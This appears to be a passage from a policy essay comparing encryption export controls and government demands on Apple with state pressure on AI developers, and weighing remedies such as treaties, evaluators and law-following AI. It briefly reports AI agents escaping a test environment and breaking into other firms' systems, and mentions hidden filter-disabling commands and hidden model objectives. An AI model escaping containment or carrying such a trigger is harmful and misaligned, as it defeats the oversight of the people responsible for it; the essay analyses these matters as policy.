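The US government had also exposed itself. A week after the announcement, the websites of the Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal jobs service were still listed as accepting export-grade encryption. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes a server, connected to a live state election in Australia, that was vulnerable to Logjam. One member of the team that examined the system knew about the flaw during the election but could not discuss it publicly until browser makers had been told.

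A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016. The DROWN paper, as quoted by a reader in Schneier on Security's *DROWN Attack* (2016), notes that the export rules had weakened three basic methods and that each had now led to a serious attack. In Dark Reading's *FREAK Out*, the cryptographer Matthew Green says that officials' attempt to keep encryption breakable was "still hurting us" long after they had abandoned it. The scans measured how many servers were exposed, not how many people were harmed, and nothing suggests a catastrophe. They do show that a weakness can last 15 years longer than the policy that created it, and that a rule aimed at foreigners can endanger the people it was meant to protect.

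### How a mandated weakness spreads

Anyone with enough computing power can break a weakened cipher, whether they are an NSA analyst or a criminal. Export-grade encryption therefore gave American agencies an advantage only while few others had that power. By 2015, many more people could exploit the same weakness. According to *The New South Wales iVote System*, the Logjam team could by then do the slowest part of breaking the encryption in about a week, with open-source software and spare time on a cluster of computers.

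A government could instead leave the encryption strong and require a special key for officials. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) also argues against this. Whoever stores the keys becomes a target, because a thief who gets them can read many people's messages. The added complexity creates more places for mistakes. Well-designed services now delete temporary keys after use so that a later theft reveals less, and permanent access for officials would weaken that protection. If one country can demand access, others will demand it too.

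In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders took control of functions in Vodafone's Greek telephone network that existed so the authorities could carry out lawful wiretaps. The intruders used them to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

Supporters of access can reply that police also protect people, and that an investigation may fail if officers cannot read a suspect's messages. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson and colleagues answer that agencies predicted in the 1990s that they would be "going dark", yet the government dropped its demands and innovation on the internet flourished. Some investigations may still have suffered. Their advice to legislators is easier to defend. They want legislators to reject demands for access unless the proposal is technically concrete and answers the questions raised in the report.

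### Apple and the FBI

In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help agents guess the passcode of a dead gunman's iPhone. He and his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI said it needed access to only one phone. Apple replied that the software would work on other phones too, and that once it existed, other police forces and governments would ask for it.

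DROWN became public during the dispute. Threatpost reported that security experts connected the two, because export-grade encryption had shown what happens when a government has its own industry weaken a product.

The FBI dropped the case in March after paying an outside company to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on the order. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had not explored all its technical options before going to court. He also reported that one FBI official seemed disappointed that unlocking the phone without Apple's help had ended the case. Some officials may have wanted a legal precedent as well as the contents of the phone, a motive that the race for better technology does not explain.

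### The British notices to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act lets the home secretary issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to maintain a way for the authorities to reach users' data. In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one. The notice covered users worldwide. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature encrypts data stored in iCloud so that even Apple cannot read it. In August *Computer Weekly* reported on a tribunal document, based on "assumed facts", which indicated that the notice extended beyond this feature to everything users stored in iCloud.

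Apple refused to create a back door. It withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users on 24 February 2025, and in March it challenged the government's notice demanding access before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court. British customers therefore lost some protection. When a government forbids the stronger product, customers can end up less safe even if the developer keeps to its principles.

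The secrecy was stricter than in the American cases. According to the FIPR's *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025), a company may not reveal that it has received such a notice, even to the US Congress. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep the case's existence and the parties' names secret, as the judges Singh and Johnson recorded in 2025. The public learned of the notice only because someone leaked it.

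Britain dropped its worldwide demand after months of talks with the Trump administration. It then issued a second notice, which EFF (2025) described in October as limited to British users. In August, Liberty (2026), a civil rights group with its own case against the notices, announced that Apple had brought a second complaint.

On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the Home Office could no longer refuse to confirm that Apple had received a notice. The judges found that ministers, senior officials or advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the order that the Home Office would not acknowledge (Stanciuc, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, 2026). In February that year, the information commissioner had still let the Home Office neither confirm nor deny that it held information about a notice to Apple (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department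 (Home Office)*, 2026).

The ruling does not cancel the notice or reveal its contents. British users still cannot use Advanced Data Protection, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. A government spokesperson quoted in The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* said that Apple had lawfully helped the authorities catch criminals for years. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The questions the tribunal can hear in public include whether officials may use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. That question resembles the dispute over who decides an AI model's safeguards.

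### Whether a race caused the pressure

Rivalry with the Soviet Union was part of the reason for the early controls, because the NSA wanted to read foreign governments' messages. Officials wanted to stop others from having encryption as good as the government's own. They were not cutting corners in a race to build better encryption before the Soviets did.

The later cases depend even less on a rival. The administration proposed Clipper after the Soviet Union had collapsed, mainly so that police could keep tapping phones, and the FBI and the Home Office wanted access for investigations. These cases pass the test of cause. The export limits provide some evidence on the test of remedy because they lasted about eight years after the Soviet collapse, although officials could still point to terrorists and other hostile states to justify them.

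The evidence on the test of effect is clearer here than in the nuclear history. Companies in a hurry did ship buggy browsers, but they would have had no commercial reason to offer foreigners only a 40-bit key when competitors sold stronger ones. Competition pushed developers to improve protection that the state wanted weakened, so ending that competition would have removed one of the main defences against the controls.

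The history of cryptography controls is strong evidence against the view that state pressure is always part of a race. But it does not refute the narrower claim that today's pressure on AI developers comes mostly from rivalry with China.

### Why AI developers may lack these defences

Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, and anyone with an ordinary computer could run it, whereas a frontier model requires data centres full of specialised chips. Officials can find these data centres and control their supplies, and a researcher who resigns in protest cannot rebuild the model at home. Someone could publish a finished model's weights, but that would give everyone access to its dangerous abilities, so a careful developer would be among the least willing to do it.

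Publication also helped outsiders find faults. Researchers discovered the lasting damage from export-grade encryption by studying public protocols and scanning public servers. If a government ordered a change to a closed AI model, outsiders could question the public version but not inspect its weights, and they might never see a classified version. They might still find some faults, as Blaze found a serious flaw in Clipper without knowing its secret cipher, but he was looking for a specific, checkable failure. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the auditors who could only question the model did not find its hidden objective.

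Courts may also help AI developers less than they helped cryptographers. Bernstein could argue that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but nobody reads billions of model weights that way. A free-speech objection to forced retraining might be more likely to succeed. Delay is another obstacle, since the tribunal did not confirm that any notice existed until 22 months after Britain first issued one to Apple. In jhallard's scenario, a seized AI model falls behind its competitors within three months.

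Customers may be the strongest remaining defence against state compulsion. Foreign banks and hospitals have reason to avoid a model that American officials can secretly alter, just as foreigners avoided Clipper. But this defence works only if customers can find out about the alteration and have another supplier. Governments are also much keener to buy advanced AI than they were to buy strong encryption for private use, so if one developer refuses their terms, a competitor can gain a large customer by accepting them.

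### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas many AI safeguards protect other people from the user. Anthropic's two limits protected Americans from surveillance and people near a battlefield from an unreliable weapon, but the customer, the Pentagon, wanted the limits removed. Market pressure, which favoured strong encryption, may therefore favour weak limits on AI. The state and the market both favour weakening some AI safeguards, which makes the second position more plausible for AI than for cryptography.

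In some AI cases, a mandated weakness also spreads less easily than one in encryption. If Anthropic had deleted two clauses from its Pentagon contract, no foreign government would have gained access to anything. The argument from encryption does apply to technical changes, such as retraining a model to drop its refusals or adding a hidden command that switches its filters off. Thieves could steal the retrained weights, and anyone who learned the command could use it. Another government could also ask for the same version, and a developer that had already made one could not truthfully say that it didn't exist.

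## Whether remedies for racing also work against compulsion

If state pressure on AI developers is part of the race, an agreement that ended the race should end most of the pressure too. No such agreement exists, so nobody can observe this directly. But several proposals from the second half of 2026 for slowing AI development show what a government would have to give up to accept them.

### Agreements to slow down

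On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan reports that the signatories included senior executives (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would make a deliberate slowdown possible (text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

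The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary. Their request to the government set no limit on what officials could demand of developers, even though the same government had forced Anthropic's best models offline weeks earlier. Granting it would give officials more control over developers than they had in June.

The idea gained support after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps in September:

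1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the same kind of continuing access that its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The third step could remove one motive for compulsion. A government that no longer feared a rival would have less reason to make a developer skip a test or release a model early. But an agreement about speed would not cover demands unrelated to the rival, such as an order to build an obedient model for the police.

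Negotiators are unlikely to close that gap, because countries bargain over what threatens them. China gains little security if the United States promises not to spy on Americans, and the United States gains little from the equivalent Chinese promise. Agreements can restrain governments when both sides benefit. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation was unenforceable, but it concerned something a government might otherwise ask a developer to build.

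The race model shows how much this gap could matter. With a lead of 0.2, a safety floor of 0.7 on both teams cuts the chance of disaster to 10%. If the leader's government also forbade safety above 0.7, the chance would rise to 30%, even though both countries would still be keeping their agreement.

Governments have so far done much less than Amodei proposed. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei had given Chinese officials some reason to think so. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in *The Indian Express*, he also wants to keep advanced chips from China and to ensure that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States.

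Later in September the two governments announced a hotline for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Amodei welcomed the hotline in November. It could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow anyone's research or limit what either government asks of its own companies.

### Coordination among companies

Companies might slow down together without waiting for a treaty. In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged them to do so in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. The obvious difficulty is antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and state lawmakers cannot exempt companies from federal law.

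Companies would therefore need federal officials' permission to coordinate. An administration could let them coordinate on safety tests but prosecute them if they agreed to refuse its military terms. It could also threaten to withdraw permission whenever it wanted something else. Coordination would ease the race between companies, but it would probably give the government more power over them.

A weaker version would do little even about racing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research is unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Only the companies, and any officials who could demand access, would then have the most capable systems.

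### Who checks, and who gets checked

To show that it was keeping a promise to slow down, a government would need to know where advanced chips are and what its developers train on them, and it would need the power to stop a training run. Officials could use the same information and power to threaten a developer over an unrelated dispute, so verification would also make it easier for the government to compel its developers.

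Verification would restrain governments more if it covered their own projects. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* objects that many proposals for a pause, including the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, target private companies and ignore state programmes. Under such a pause, research could move to organisations with less oversight. The essay proposes international inspections and calls on governments to publish their alignment methods, the techniques for making AI systems behave as intended. Publication might prevent accidents in every country. But the essay overstates the claim that these methods are useless for gaining an advantage, since by its own account some of them also make models more capable. Many of the methods would also be useful to a leader who wanted a perfectly obedient system.

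Embedded evaluators are more promising, although Amodei proposed them as a check on companies. Evaluators who confirm that a company follows its stated safeguards would have a good chance of noticing if it quietly dropped one under government pressure. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

Whether evaluators placed inside AI developers would help against state compulsion depends on whom they work for and what they are allowed to disclose. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state. If AI evaluators did too, officials would have their own people inside each developer. Independent evaluators would need security clearances to examine a classified model, and could then face prosecution for describing what they found.

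### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

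The president signed the accord, but its commitments bind only the companies. In the passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the government does not promise to respect a developer's limits, disclose its own demands or give reasons for its orders.

The auditors might not object to a dangerous model either, because they are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If a government forced a company to retrain a model to obey any official, and the model obeyed, the controls would be operating as intended. The accord gives the government few new powers, because it neither creates an official auditor nor fixes a testing method. But it says that putting the steps into law "may make sense". If that happened, the effect on state power would depend on who appointed the auditors.

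### Laws that limit the government

A statute can restrain officials whether or not they fear a rival. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, spying on Americans with AI, or letting AI launch nuclear weapons. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports her argument that the dispute with Anthropic might never have happened if such limits had already been law. This is plausible because "all lawful uses" would then have excluded most of what worried the company.

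In the same statement, quoted in CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*, Slotkin said that "we must win the AI race against China". She evidently thinks a country can keep racing and still restrain its own armed forces. If she is right, people who want limits on state power need not wait for a treaty.

Representative Sam Liccardo instead tried to protect the developer directly. His amendment to the Defense Production Act would have stopped federal agencies from retaliating against technology companies that limit how others use their products in order to reduce risks to Americans. It failed along party lines in March, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).

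| Proposal in Congress | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liccardo's amendment | Forbid retaliation against companies that limit risky uses | Failed in March |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Ban three military uses of AI | Not passed |
| Gillibrand's bill | Ban AI in nuclear targeting | Not passed, and the Senate committee left the ban out of its defence bill |
| Coons–Reed bill | Require human supervision of weapons and ban nuclear launch by AI | Mostly in the Senate committee's defence bill, which has stalled |

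The committee also adopted substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wants people to keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A broader law on frontier AI may take longer. Many senior Democrats privately preferred to hold back their text until the next Congress, according to a newsletter reproduced by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

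Even a good statute has limits. Slotkin's bill covers only the Pentagon, so a domestic police agency could still use AI in ways the bill forbids soldiers to. According to its summary, the bill would keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons with the president, which guards against a faulty machine but not a reckless president. A statute also has to be enforced. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that autonomous weapons work as expected, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut the office's funds by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, find that important gaps remain in what Congress is considering.

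### Courts and disclosure

Courts can enforce limits on the government, as Anthropic's victory in California showed, but only if somebody who knows about an order challenges it. The government's collection of Americans' phone records shows how long that can take. In 2006 a secret court began to approve bulk collection under a law on business records. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013. That year, a judge of the secret court noted that no company that had received such an order had ever challenged it. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the programme.

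Disclosure would let courts, legislators and customers react sooner to compulsion. But most current proposals would make companies disclose information to the government. LawAI wants mandatory incident reports and more visibility into how developers use AI internally. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose protecting employees who report dangers to "appropriate government offices". An employee who wanted to report that officials had ordered the removal of a safeguard might have to go to those officials' colleagues.

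A rule against compulsion would have to make information flow the other way, from agencies to Congress and the public. Congress could require agencies to tell it within a few days of asking a developer to weaken a safeguard, and to publish the request once secrecy was no longer necessary. American companies may already publish rough numbers of some national-security demands for users' data, but a count would not be enough for AI, because one demand about one model could matter more than thousands of others. Disclosure also fails if the legislators who receive the report approve of the request or are forbidden to discuss it.

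### Refusing together

A government can't replace a reluctant developer if every capable developer refuses. After the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist pressure to loosen limits on military use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, and OpenAI made its deal anyway.

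Employees have more power if they are ready to stop work, but that power will shrink as AI does more of the research. An agreement between the companies would be stronger, but it would face the antitrust problem in its most severe form, because the government would have to permit a boycott of itself. It would also be hard to defend as democratic, since people who object to one company having a veto over an elected government would object even more to a cartel having one. The same companies could also jointly refuse a safety test.

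### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose "law-following AI" as a safeguard that would work even after the government has the model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates their proposal that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when these would serve the people who direct them. The idea comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. For example, an accountant who commits fraud on an employer's instructions is still responsible for it. An AI agent with a similar duty would restore part of the check that is lost when software replaces soldiers and civil servants.

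Suppose a president tells an AI-run security force to arrest opposition legislators. If the order is plainly illegal, a law-following system refuses. But the president's lawyers may have written an opinion that calls the arrests lawful under an emergency decree, and no court has ruled. The designers must decide in advance what the system does when it is unsure whether an order is legal. If it obeys, a president can get around the safeguard with a plausible legal argument. If it refuses, it will also block some legitimate police work, and officials will have a good reason to want a different system. Secrecy makes the choice harder, because the system may be unable to tell whether a warrant is genuine.

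Designing AI systems to follow the law does not protect against harmful orders that are lawful. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI does them at great speed or scale, and that existing laws may not cover them. Surveillance law already has gaps of this kind. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. A law-following system would also enforce the laws of a government that can write its own.

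A government that can compel retraining can also remove the training that makes a system refuse. Market demand may not prevent this. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that an old prediction, that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could credibly make them safe, has not come true. Law-following AI would therefore need a statute that requires it in government systems and forbids officials to order its removal. With that protection, it could stop some of the worst orders, such as one for a plainly illegal seizure of power, even if the order was secret and no court had ruled on it.

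### Independence and oversight

Any measure that helps a developer resist a harmful order may also help it resist a protective one. A company could have used Liccardo's amendment to defend a limit on surveillance, for example, but a careless company might have used it to withhold test results by describing its refusal to share them as a limit that reduced risk.

As a simplified example, suppose a government would issue ten orders that developers oppose. Seven are protective and prevent one unit of harm each, while three are harmful and cause four units each. If developers must obey, the orders prevent 7 units and cause 12, so the public is worse off by 5. If developers can always refuse, the orders have no effect. Now suppose an independent reviewer stops 80% of the harmful orders and mistakenly stops 20% of the protective ones. The remaining orders prevent 5.6 units and cause 2.4, so the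 public gains 3.2. If each harmful order caused only two units, compulsory obedience would be better than a right to refuse, but review would still be best.

The numbers are invented, and no reviewer's error rate is known. Averages also obscure extreme cases, since a single order could help a leader seize power and a single refusal could leave a dangerous model running. Still, the example suggests that whether to trust the government or companies matters less than whether someone else can tell a bad order from a good one.

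The people who most want AI regulated, including Anthropic's leaders, are asking for more state authority. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow. Winter and Bullock want definitions that regulators can update faster than Congress can amend a statute. That would help officials keep up with the technology, but it would also let them widen their own powers.

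Congress could reduce the risk of compulsion by separating powers that officials now hold together. It could let an agency ban a release without letting it demand that a developer remove a safeguard. An official could still offer to lift a ban in return for a concession, so the law would also have to forbid any condition unrelated to the danger that justified the ban.

It would also help if the regulator were not the customer. The Pentagon wants to use AI, so it has a reason to treat a developer's refusal as a danger. State governments have police forces but no armies or foreign intelligence services, so they have fewer reasons to want a model's military limits removed. A federal law that cancelled state rules could therefore remove some of the oversight least likely to be abused. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi noted in December that Amodei opposes a broad law of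 that kind, though thezvi considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

The table compares how the remedies would work if governments or companies adopted them. Its entries are judgements, and several depend on unsettled details.

| Remedy | Effect on racing | Effect on state compulsion | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between countries | Large, if both comply | Removes demands based on fear of a rival | One side refuses or cheats |
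| Verification | Makes agreements credible | Strengthens the government at home | State projects escape inspection |
| Coordination among companies | Moderate | Probably strengthens the government | Antitrust law, or one company stays out |
| Embedded evaluators | Moderate | Some restraint, if independent | Secrecy orders silence them |
| White House accord | Small | Almost none | Companies ignore it |
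| Statutory limits on use | Small | Restrains the uses and agencies it names | Officials find gaps or reinterpret it |
| Judicial review | Almost none | Restrains orders that someone challenges | Delay, deference or secrecy |
| Disclosure of demands | Almost none | Discourages quiet pressure | Officials classify the demand |
| Joint refusal | Small | Restrains the government while it holds | One capable developer agrees |
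| Law-following AI | Small | Blocks clearly illegal orders | The order is lawful, or officials compel retraining |
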